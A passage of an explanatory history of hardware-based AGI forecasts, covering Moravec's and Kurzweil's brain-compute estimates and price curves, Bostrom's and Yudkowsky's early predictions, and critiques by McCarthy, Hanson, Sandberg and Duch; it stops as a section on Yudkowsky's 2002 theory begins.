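# Why early AI safety writers rejected hardware-based forecasts of AGI, and how such forecasts returned

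## What Moravec and Kurzweil predicted and how they derived it

Hardware extrapolation is a way of forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster estimates how much computation a human brain performs, then extends the historical trend in the price of computing power to find the year when a machine that powerful becomes affordable. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and then Carnegie Mellon, developed the method from the mid-1970s. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, brought it to a much larger audience around 2000. Several founders of AI safety, the study of how to keep very capable AI systems from doing great harm, started from these forecasts and later rejected them.

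Moravec and Kurzweil both tried to predict the arrival of what is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Moravec's target was more demanding in one respect, because his "humanlike" robots had to see, move and handle objects as well as reason.

Strictly, the method only estimates when a computer at a given price will perform as many operations per second as a brain. An operation is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. Moravec counted in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, so 100 million MIPS is 10^14 operations per second. Later writers mostly count floating-point operations, and write FLOP for a total and FLOP/s for a rate. Brain-equivalent compute is the speed a computer would need to do a brain's work. Estimates of it differ so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude,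 or factors of ten.

Running compute is the rate at which a finished system computes, while training compute is the total computation used to produce it. This distinction matters for the later history, and Moravec (1998) already drew it in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, an extract from the third chapter of his book *Robot*. He imagined factory supercomputers, with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer, working through large sets of examples and then copying the results into many cheap machines. His dates are for the cheap machines, and he did not estimate how much computation the factory would need.

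### From the retina to 100 million MIPS

Nobody could count the brain's operations directly, so Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers had already reproduced in software. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion before signals reach the brain. Robot vision programs did much the same thing. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) sets out the calculation in four steps.

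1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each reports differences of light, across space or over time, in one patch of the image, so one image amounts to a million edge or motion detections.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, and therefore 100 million instructions for the whole image.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second. Matching it takes 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
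4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS.

In powers of ten, 10^6 detections × 10^2 instructions × 10 images per second × 10^5 retinas makes 10^14 operations per second.

The first three steps rest on anatomy and working programs. The fourth assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina, which Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". Scaling by neuron count instead of volume would give an answer a hundred times lower. The 1998 paper gives the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so the retina's figure would be multiplied by only 1,000, to 10^12.

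Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second also depends on a guess that software could imitate the whole brain as efficiently as existing programs imitated the retina. Divided among 100 billion neurons, the figure allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Nobody had written such programs for most of the brain or knew how to.

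Moravec cross-checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain in two ways. The first used IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or one thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. That may be so, but there was no independent evidence for the fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The second check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have long had about one megabyte for each MIPS, so this matches the estimate, but Moravec assumed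 the figure of one byte for the calculation.

### From a computing speed to a year

To turn the speed into a date, Moravec plotted how many MIPS $1,000 had bought in 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. Computing power per dollar doubled about every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. The waiting time then follows from a short formula:

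years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain-equivalent compute ÷ compute available now)

In 2000 Moravec put the gap between a personal computer and a brain at a factor of a million, which is almost exactly twenty doublings. The gap would close in 2020 with one doubling a year, in 2030 with one every 18 months, and in 2040 with one every two years. Moravec himself said "two or three decades".

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the estimate of the brain's computing power, so large errors in that estimate move the date relatively little. If the estimate is ten times too low, computing power must double 3.3 more times, which takes between three and seven years depending on the pace. Kurzweil used this argument around 2000 to answer doubts about his own brain figure, saying that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, and a factor of a million by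 seventeen. His arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the doubling continues, and it applies only to the date when sufficient hardware arrives.

Both men expected the doubling to continue, and both had reasons that went beyond Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Moravec pointed out that engineers had announced the end of progress before, in the mid-1970s, when the details on chips approached 3 micrometres, and that the industry had then sped up. He expected existing techniques to last about another decade while new kinds of component that exploit quantum effects gradually took over. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil described Moore's law as the latest of five "paradigms" and said the earlier four had produced exponential growth before the integrated circuit existed. He compared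 the IBM mainframe of his student days at MIT with a mobile phone that was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain in computing power per dollar. He expected another billionfold gain within 25 years, which would require thirty doublings, or one every ten months.

The date depends just as much on the price the forecaster picks. The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, and Moravec thought their successors ten years later would be "more than powerful enough" to match a brain. He did not forecast humanlike machines for 2008, because he saw no reason for anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person. He thought such machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. This criterion has nothing to do with neuroscience, but it moved the date to the 2020s.

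### Moravec's revisions, 1974 to 1998

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described how his estimates had changed. In 1974 he compared the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits, and he estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^12 operations per second. AI laboratories then used machines that ran at 1 MIPS, or 10^6 operations per second. He had also charted the price of a transistor, which fell from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and a cent in 1970. By then Intel sold a whole processor on a chip, and he reasoned that a million of these wired together would supply the trillion operations. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in ten years for a few billion dollars. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) therefore wrote that the millionfold gap "could be closed in a decade".

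No such programme came. By the end of the 1970s, Moravec was assuming an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories and a wait of about twenty years. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he expected that a ten-million-dollar computer would be powerful enough for human equivalence by the start of the twenty-first century.

In the mid-1980s even a supercomputer reserved for AI looked unlikely, and he redid the sums for a book. Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, replaced the count of switching operations with the retina. The retina came to 10^9 operations per second, and scaling up by the number of neurons gave 10^13 for the whole brain. If prices kept falling at the same rate, the book calculated, a supercomputer costing $10 million would have that power before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would have it by 2030. (His note of 2004 remembers the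 second forecast a little differently, as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.)

For *Robot*, ten years later, he scaled by volume instead of neuron count, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the requirement to 10^14. But computing prices had fallen faster in the 1990s than before, which roughly cancelled the increase, so a $1,000 machine would still meet the requirement by about 2030.

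Over a quarter of a century, Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain grew a hundredfold, and his predicted date moved from the mid-1980s to about 2000 and then to 2030. The higher estimate explains little of the delay. By Moravec's own account, the early dates failed because they assumed that a government would pay for the machine. Each time he assumed a less wealthy buyer, he had to move the date back to when a sufficiently powerful machine would be cheaper.

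### Kurzweil's larger brain and earlier date

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between neurons. He assumed 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at every connection. The product is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, two hundred times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil's estimate is higher because he counted every signal that passes between neurons, whereas Moravec counted only the computation needed to produce the same useful result, which he assumed a good program could do with fewer calculations.

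Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was two hundred times Moravec's, yet he predicted an earlier date. In *The Singularity*, a conversation published in the online magazine Edge, he said that $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his figure for the brain, in about twenty years, or around 2020. The higher estimate required fewer than eight extra doublings, and his price curve, which he expected to keep getting steeper, made up for them.

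Kurzweil (2005) reworked the estimate in *The Singularity Is Near*. He collected estimates for particular regions of the brain, including Moravec's for the retina, which implied between 10^14 and 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. He settled on 10^16 as a cautious figure for reproducing what the brain does, and on 10^19 for copying an individual person's mind, which would require simulating every neuron in detail. He predicted that a $1,000 machine would reach 10^16 by around 2020 and that the software would take about a decade longer. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which judges must mistake a machine for a person in a written conversation, in 2029.

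Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is a separate forecast. He uses the word for a period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. He reached the year by extending the price curve further. If one person's brain is equivalent to 10^16 calculations per second, ten billion brains are equivalent to 10^26, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. A world that spent a trillion dollars a year on computing would then add a billion times the thinking capacity of the human race every year. Price trends are not evidence for or against his further claim that this capacity would transform civilisation, which is a judgment about what intelligence can do.

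### Three claims that readers merge

Moravec and Kurzweil often discussed hardware and intelligent machines together, and readers have tended to conflate three kinds of claim that need different evidence. A hardware date is a forecast of when a computer of a given speed will sell at a given price. A pacing claim is that AI improves about as fast as researchers get faster computers. An arrival date is a forecast of when machines will match people. A hardware date can be right while human-level machines remain decades away, and computing power could set the pace of AI even if every estimate of the brain's computing power were worthless.

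Moravec made all three claims and usually kept them apart. In 1978 he wrote that a powerful enough computer must also be "properly programmed", and that the time this would take was "a matter of controversy". In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected sufficient hardware in less than fifty years, immediately raised the question of software, and placed robots that reason like people in the 2030s. In his 1998 paper, he predicted cheap brain-equivalent hardware in the 2020s but expected the last human strongholds, which he listed as locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, to fall "within another half century". In *Rise of the Robots*, he likewise expected machines running 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after the hardware became cheap. These distinctions later mattered in a dispute over whether he had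 predicted AGI for 2010.

| Forecast | Brain-equivalent compute, operations per second | Hardware date | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | about 10^12 | $10 million machine by about 2000 | "truly smart machines by 2010" |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million machine before 2010, $1,000 machine by 2030 | within about fifty years |
| Moravec, 1991 | 10^13 | in less than fifty years | 2030–2040 |
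| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 machine in the 2020s | within about fifty years |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 machine by about 2020 | 2029 |

In 1978 Moravec based his arrival date on an analogy with evolution, not on a price curve. Evolution had taken about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, as long again to reach simple vertebrates, and as long again to reach humans. Technology had electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980, so he expected smart ones after another thirty years. The analogy is loose, but it reflects his view that the software could not depend on a wildly improbable discovery. Evolution, he reasoned, had produced considerable intelligence several times, in octopuses and crows as well as in apes, and had done so by small steps. In 2000 he still said that his route through ever more capable robots "demands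 no great theories or insights". Kurzweil agreed that the software was the contested part, and he expected engineers to get it largely by figuring out how the brain works.

Of the three claims, the pacing claim matters most because it connects hardware to the arrival of AGI. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) wrote, "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." His evidence came from thirty years of work in his own field, computer vision. A machine of 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one of 10 MIPS could track patches of grey as guided missiles do, and one of 100 MIPS could keep a vehicle on a road. He put coarse three-dimensional awareness of a room at 1,000 MIPS and finding objects in clutter at 10,000. He projected the last figure from programs that did the job in about an hour at 10 MIPS.

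He also argued that AI had disappointed for three decades because researchers' computers were too slow for the ideas they had accumulated. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Budgets had shrunk as fast as computing had become cheaper, and researchers had moved from ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. In 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, needed five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles. After 1990 the price of a research computer stopped falling and its power began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. In those years programs learned to read unusual typefaces and take dictation, and robots drove across country.

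This is good evidence that a lack of computing power had held back perception. It is weaker evidence that computing power alone determines the rate of progress, because Moravec also reported gains from better methods. In 1992 his laboratory found "economies of scale and other tricks" that cut the computation needed to build three-dimensional maps a hundredfold, a gain equal to nearly seven years of yearly doubling in computing power. Computer chess, his favourite example, required a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves examined and, by his own description, a handful of good ideas.

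John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, ran the laboratory at Stanford and was Moravec's adviser, took the opposite view. He held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs; he joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) doubted Moravec's conclusions for two reasons. He argued that nobody could guarantee that current ideas would yield human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, a thousand times the speedup Moravec asked for. He also held that the machines of the day could already achieve it if programmed well enough.

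Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known but impractical. McCarthy replied that, by Moravec's own estimates, a full analysis of one large picture should take 160,000 seconds (about 44 hours) on the laboratory's computer and 32,000 seconds (about nine hours) on the newer model. Moravec had already used several times that much machine time, so if he knew the solution, he could run it slowly and show the result. This is a decisive objection to the claim that the solutions were known. It is a weaker objection to the claim that computing power set the pace of progress, which Moravec based on the speed of experiment. A researcher who waits two days for each picture will try few programs and so is unlikely to find the right one. McCarthy partly conceded this, allowing that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase in computing power.

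McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". Moravec thought Deep Blue was approaching the power of a mind, but McCarthy thought it used computation in place of understanding, and he took the amount of computation as a measure of what the programmers did not know about how people play. Most researchers believed that AI needed fundamental new ideas, and McCarthy concluded that nobody could predict when it would reach the human level. When people asked him in 1987 how long it would take, he answered that he could only say between 5 and 500 years.

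## 1996–2000: early believers and the first objections

McCarthy would not name a date for human-level AI, but two young writers who later helped found AI safety did, and both started from the growth of computing power. They were Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American teenager who posted long essays to internet mailing lists. Their circle had taken the term "singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who used it for the creation of intelligence greater than human. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted this within thirty years and gave the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware progress as his reason.

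### Bostrom's hardware dates

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) presented the case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science and social skills.

He took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, scaled up from the retina, as the least that a machine would probably need. His own upper estimate counted every signal in the brain:

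10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10^17 operations per second

The exact product is 2.5 × 10^17. Bostrom thought the true figure might be far lower, because large groups of neurons often must fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a program need not copy that redundancy.

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, six doublings short of the lower figure and about seventeen short of the upper one. If speeds doubled every 12 or 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure in 2004 or 2008 and the upper figure in 2015 or 2024. AI researchers, who seldom had the best machines, might wait up to ten years longer. Bostrom also thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, which was earlier than both dates for the upper figure.

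The early dates had a different weakness. A machine with only 10^14 operations per second would need software that reproduced the combined behaviour of a thousand neurons without simulating each one. Bostrom conceded that engineers might learn to write such software only by first building a whole artificial brain. In that case, the first human-level AI would need a computer closer to the upper figure, and the more efficient software would come later.

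He expected the software to come from neuroscience and saw little promise in CYC, a project whose staff had spent over a decade entering facts and rules by hand. He proposed to give a network of artificial neurons the brain's learning rules and roughly the structure of a newborn's cortex, connect it to cameras, microphones and robot limbs, and let it learn as a child does. Whether this could work soon depended on how much of the brain's structure the genes supply. If every mental ability needed its own complex inborn circuit, neuroscientists would have a huge amount to copy.

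Bostrom concluded from several findings that engineers might need rather little neuroscience. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and species. Bostrom made what he called "a wild guess" that engineers would have the neuroscience they needed in about fifteen years, by 2012.

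He doubted that backpropagation, the usual method of training artificial neural networks, would work, because it handled a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Engineers have since used it to train networks with many billions of connections. His hope that simple learning rules would succeed on large machines has held up better than his doubts about backpropagation.

Bostrom also accepted Moravec's explanation that AI had stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s because researchers' computers were stuck at about a million operations per second. In the first version of the paper, Bostrom (1997) wrote that with human-equivalent hardware in prospect, "the reason for AI's past failure will then no longer obtain". This assumes that slow hardware was the only reason. Programs run on computers that are far too slow will fail whether or not the ideas behind them are right, so the failures of those decades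 could not show that the ideas were adequate.

Bostrom added four postscripts as his dates approached. In October 1998 he reported that the US government had ordered a machine capable of 10^13 operations per second, which was on trend or slightly ahead. In August 2000 he judged that hardware was advancing somewhat faster than expected, since IBM planned to have a machine capable of more than 10^15 operations per second around 2005. He now advised forecasters to track how much computing power a fixed sum such as $100 million would buy, because the gains were coming more from linking many processors than from making each one faster.

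By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. This exceeded Moravec's figure for the brain but was only about a quarter of the speed Bostrom had, five years earlier, expected from IBM. Bostrom also described Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate neurons in much finer detail, and calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a hundred times his old upper estimate. He knew of no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he explained that he had set out only the case for early superintelligence, and that he thought it less than 50% likely by 2033.

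Supercomputers passed the lower figure between 2004 and 2008, as he had forecast. Human-level AI did not follow, but this was a weak test of his view, because he had allowed another decade for AI researchers to get such machines and had made the lower figure depend on knowledge of the cortex that nobody yet had. The larger problem was that he could measure progress only in hardware. In the postscripts he gave the speed of each new supercomputer, but he wrote only that software progress was harder to quantify or that no breakthrough had come.

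### Yudkowsky's forecasts

In November 1996, Yudkowsky announced an essay to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology (*Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, 1996). He advised readers to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reproduces the essay's opening, in which Yudkowsky asks what will happen once AIs do the research that makes computers faster.

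Yudkowsky used Moore's law to describe what would follow human-level AI, but his argument gives no date for when human-level AI would arrive. He supposed that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AIs as capable as human engineers take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' work in one calendar year, the next in six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches four years, at which point computing speed would, in theory, become infinite.

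The economist Robin Hanson, then at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged the passage on the same list in September 1998. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, replied that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback and that it "does not describe a plausible situation". He wrote that nobody could justify an endless series of doublings or assume that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He thought the real process would go faster, because the passage left out nanotechnology and counted only gains in speed, not in intelligence.

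In the same message he wrote that, given computing power equal to one human brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could have an AI of more than human scientific ability running within five years. With much less computing power he would need about ten years, and a substantial fraction of the Internet of 1998 would be enough. On this view the world already had the hardware. "We passed the point of no return in 1996," he wrote. He said he expected the singularity "because I, personally, think I can do it."

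Hanson wanted a technical analysis of timing and did not think he had received one. Yudkowsky (1998) replied later that day that his longer writings contained the analysis, and that posting one of them would bring the mailing list "to its knees". Another of these writings, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), had the subtitle "A Series of Educated Guesses".

Another participant in the debate objected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* that processors had become much faster over a century "without much increase in rates of progress". The reply was that computers might still supply too small a share of the world's total thinking power for their effect to be visible. The historical record was consistent with both positions.

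In his best-known early forecast, from 1999, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the "most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence" and 2006 as the most optimistic. A list member quoted the forecast in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. A seed AI is a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly improves its own design until it surpasses people. When someone asked where 2020 came from, Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity?* that AI researchers would need that long "to think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things". He added that he would like to have it done by 2005.

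*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) explains the hurry. Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first: nanotechnology by 2010, AI in 2020, and the copying of human minds into computers in 2040. He expected military nanotechnology to kill most or possibly all of humanity, and he thought only a superhuman AI could prevent this. AI therefore had to come first, so he set a target of 2010, preferably 2005. He said this was "not the most likely date", and his forecast remained 2020.

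In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) grouped his teenage forecast with those of Moravec and Kurzweil as examples of a method that does not work. His original explanations fit that description only loosely. He based his 2020 date on a low opinion of other researchers, and did not estimate the brain's computing power or extend a price curve. In the plan he had already denied that AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", and said it needed a tremendous amount of original design.

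He still saw a use for more hardware, though. If nanotechnology came first, he proposed to run a "brute-force" seed AI on the very powerful computers it would make possible, and to make up for the program's lack of intelligence by letting it search through more possibilities. He thought the evolution of human intelligence made this "worth a shot". At twenty, he believed that hardware was no longer the obstacle, and that enough of it could replace understanding that nobody yet had.

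### Hanson asks whose computer sets the pace

Hanson had questioned Moravec six months before challenging Yudkowsky. The journal now called the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published Moravec's 1998 paper with readers' comments and his replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) wrote that the article had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI, but he complained that Moravec had not dealt with obvious objections.

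Moravec had argued that AI stalled between 1960 and 1990 because the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. Hanson asked whose computer determined the rate of AI progress. If it was the median researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the fastest computer available to any researcher, Moravec had to show how fast that computer was over those thirty years.

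Moravec answered that almost no AI researcher had a supercomputer, because most of the few that existed were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Cheap substitutes had disappointed him. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical trying half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, and his desktop workstation already gave him 20. He agreed that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have multiplied their computing power by a hundred, which was worth about seven years of progress. But he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%.

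Hanson replied that the plan would still be worthwhile by Moravec's own reasoning, since 1% of the researchers sharing 10% of the money would each have ten times as much computing power, and he asked whether Moravec endorsed it. Moravec then qualified his claim. He wrote that if someone handed a few researchers 100 trillion operations per second overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore", but he still thought that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances". This claim covered only the conditions of 1998, so it didn't imply that computing power would remain the main constraint until machines matched people.

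Another commentator, David Villa, asked why nobody would spend $20 million on a machine within reach of human intelligence, if only to prove that it was possible. Moravec replied that it would cost hundreds of millions, and that too few people believed it would pay off. He argued that computing power grew only in proportion to spending but exponentially with time, so he was content to work patiently towards "AI around 2020".

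Hanson's second objection was that Moravec's examples might not represent AI as a whole. Moravec had cited chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition as fields where progress kept pace with computers. Hanson noted that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought slow computers limited progress there. These researchers instead chose problems they believed were limited by how much a program knew, and they attributed their slow progress to the amount of knowledge they had to encode. If they were right, there was no reason to expect progress on their problems to follow processor speed, and Moravec had sampled only fields that were limited by hardware.

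Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by imitating conscious reasoning. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson at once asked whether Moravec accepted that gathering this knowledge might not speed up with the hardware. Moravec answered that larger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. He expected a commercial robot industry to pay for this work but did not say how quickly it would go, which left Hanson's objection unanswered.

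### Sandberg and Duch on the brain estimate

Anders Sandberg, who knew the brain from neural simulations, began by calling Moravec's estimates of its capacity "fairly robust", but his detailed comments in the peer commentary raised several objections. He noted that MIPS figures depend heavily on the type of processor and the test program. He also noted that the retina is a flat, highly optimised and unusually regular tissue, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. Sandberg preferred to scale by the number of neurons, which makes the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina, not 100,000 times. He mistakenly wrote that Moravec's total might therefore be too small, when a smaller multiplier would mean it was too large.

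Sandberg based his own estimate on the cortex instead of the retina. He divided its 30 billion neurons into roughly 10^8 columns of about 100 neurons, with each column representing a single state. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. With 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction to process each signal, the cortex needs 10^16 instructions per second, or 10^10 MIPS, which is a hundred times Moravec's figure.

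Moravec defended scaling by volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice their size, so evolution should get the most computation out of each unit of volume, however it divides that volume into cells. He admitted that the retina might be a poor sample of the brain, but he could not tell in which direction it was biased. The retina has to be thin and transparent, which might have forced evolution to pack its computation unusually tightly, or might have prevented better designs that the rest of the brain could use. He rejected Sandberg's count of signals because he thought only the final result mattered, "not the fuss in doing it".

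Neither man could prove his figure, but a hundredfold difference would move the hardware date by only seven to thirteen years. Sandberg ended by asking, "How much do algorithms matter?" The answer could have moved the date much further. Moravec replied only that specialised program designs seemed much better than neural networks for robots, and referred him to a forthcoming book.

Wlodzislaw Duch, who ran a computational intelligence laboratory at the Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, Poland, was surprised that Moravec put so much emphasis on speed. He noted that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would perform each second, and "not much came out of it". He listed problems that a faster processor does not solve by itself, such as how to represent complex knowledge, common sense, time and space. He called speed "just one necessary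 condition" and said the right structure was another. In his view, that structure was fairly simple for chess, more complex for Go and still more complex for everyday thought.

In reply, Moravec asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, and he estimated that AI researchers had worked with computers a hundred million times too weak. This is a good argument that a mind needs enough hardware, but Duch had already granted that. In his paper, Bostrom concluded that a large cortex is not enough, because whales and dolphins have much larger cortices than people but lack language and human-level abstract thought. He suspected that the missing ingredient was small, perhaps a simple change in how the cortex develops, but a forecast based only on brain size would still have overestimated a whale's intelligence.

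### Ten researchers with supercomputers

Hanson's questions prompted Moravec to build a small numerical model of his claim. It assumes that a researcher and a standard workstation with support each cost $100,000 a year. In year 1 the workstation runs at 100 MIPS, human-level AI requires 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing power halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings. If each researcher has k times the standard computing power, the hardware becomes sufficient in about year 20 − log₂ k.

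| Researchers | Computing power each | Hardware sufficient in | Researcher-years available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 workstations | year 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 workstations | year 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 workstations | year 14 | 140 |

The last column is simple multiplication, which Moravec did not include, and it shows what he was worried about. Ten researchers with supercomputers of $10 million a year each would have enough computing power six years early. To make the same discoveries in that time, however, each would have to accomplish about 140 times as much per year as a researcher in the group of 1,000. Moravec did not think they could. Many contributions came from luck, he wrote, and luck required "having enough lottery tickets". (He also left the saved salaries unspent. Putting them into hardware would have brought the date forward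 by only about one more year.)

The model did not support the claim that Moravec had built it to illustrate. Each scenario gives the year when the hardware is ready and requires the researchers to have finished their work by then. Moravec judged that ten people would not finish in time and assumed that a thousand would, but the model does not determine how many are enough.

Hanson called it "the start of a model" and named the missing part. It needed a production function, the economist's term for a rule that gives output from inputs, in this case the rate of successful trials from the speed of the computers and the number of researchers. A textbook form, which neither man wrote down, makes the point clearer:

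rate of discovery = constant × C^a × N^b

C is the computing power per researcher, N is the number of researchers, and the exponents a and b, which nobody had measured, set how much each contributes. If b is zero, only computing power matters, and the funder should dismiss nearly all the researchers. If a is zero, faster computers do not help, which is close to McCarthy's position. Hanson's hypothetical funding cut multiplies C by 10 and divides N by 100. This changes the rate of discovery by a factor of 10^(a − 2b), so research speeds up only if a is more than twice b. Moravec's remark about lottery tickets implies that b is well above zero.

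Hanson added that if large numbers of researchers could work together without getting in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough. Few people would accept this plan, because discoveries build on one another and even millions of people cannot make them all at once. The date of AGI therefore depends on how long researchers have worked on it as well as on the hardware available.

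A complete model would also need the number of trials. A few days earlier, Moravec had estimated that evolution produced human intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", counting all the failures. He concluded that engineers could succeed with a feasible amount of trial and error. They had already repeated much of evolution's work, he argued, and could sometimes find answers in biology.

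This is a reasonable argument that the search has an end, but the limit is far too high to give a date. If each trial took one second on a brain-equivalent computer, 10^18 trials would occupy a billion such computers for about 32 years. Engineers would need to be vastly more efficient than evolution, and probably are, but Moravec had no estimate of how much more. His 100 million MIPS was the compute needed to run a finished mind, and his dates left out the compute needed for the trials to find one.

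By the end of April 1998, Moravec had accepted that computing power was not the only bottleneck, and none of his critics had denied that AGI would need a lot of it. He and his critics had not settled to what extent more computing power could make up for missing ideas, or whether it would help researchers find those ideas sooner.

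## 2001–2008: Yudkowsky's case that missing knowledge sets the date

Moravec and his critics had left open how far computing power could make up for missing ideas. Over the following decade Yudkowsky argued that it could make up for a great deal, so hardware trends alone cannot predict when AGI will arrive. Builders who understand intelligence well might manage with a small computer, while those who understand it badly would need an enormous one. The date therefore depends on what people know as well as on what computers cost. Yudkowsky developed this argument, the knowledge objection, after giving up the forecasts of his teens. He was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

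### A mind with many parts

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described the human mind as a "supersystem", a set of interdependent subsystems that do different internal jobs. He compared them to the organs of a body, which stops working altogether when it loses its heart rather than becoming less efficient. His theory had five levels, from program code through the senses, concepts and thoughts to deliberation, and he expected an AI to need the right machinery at each level.

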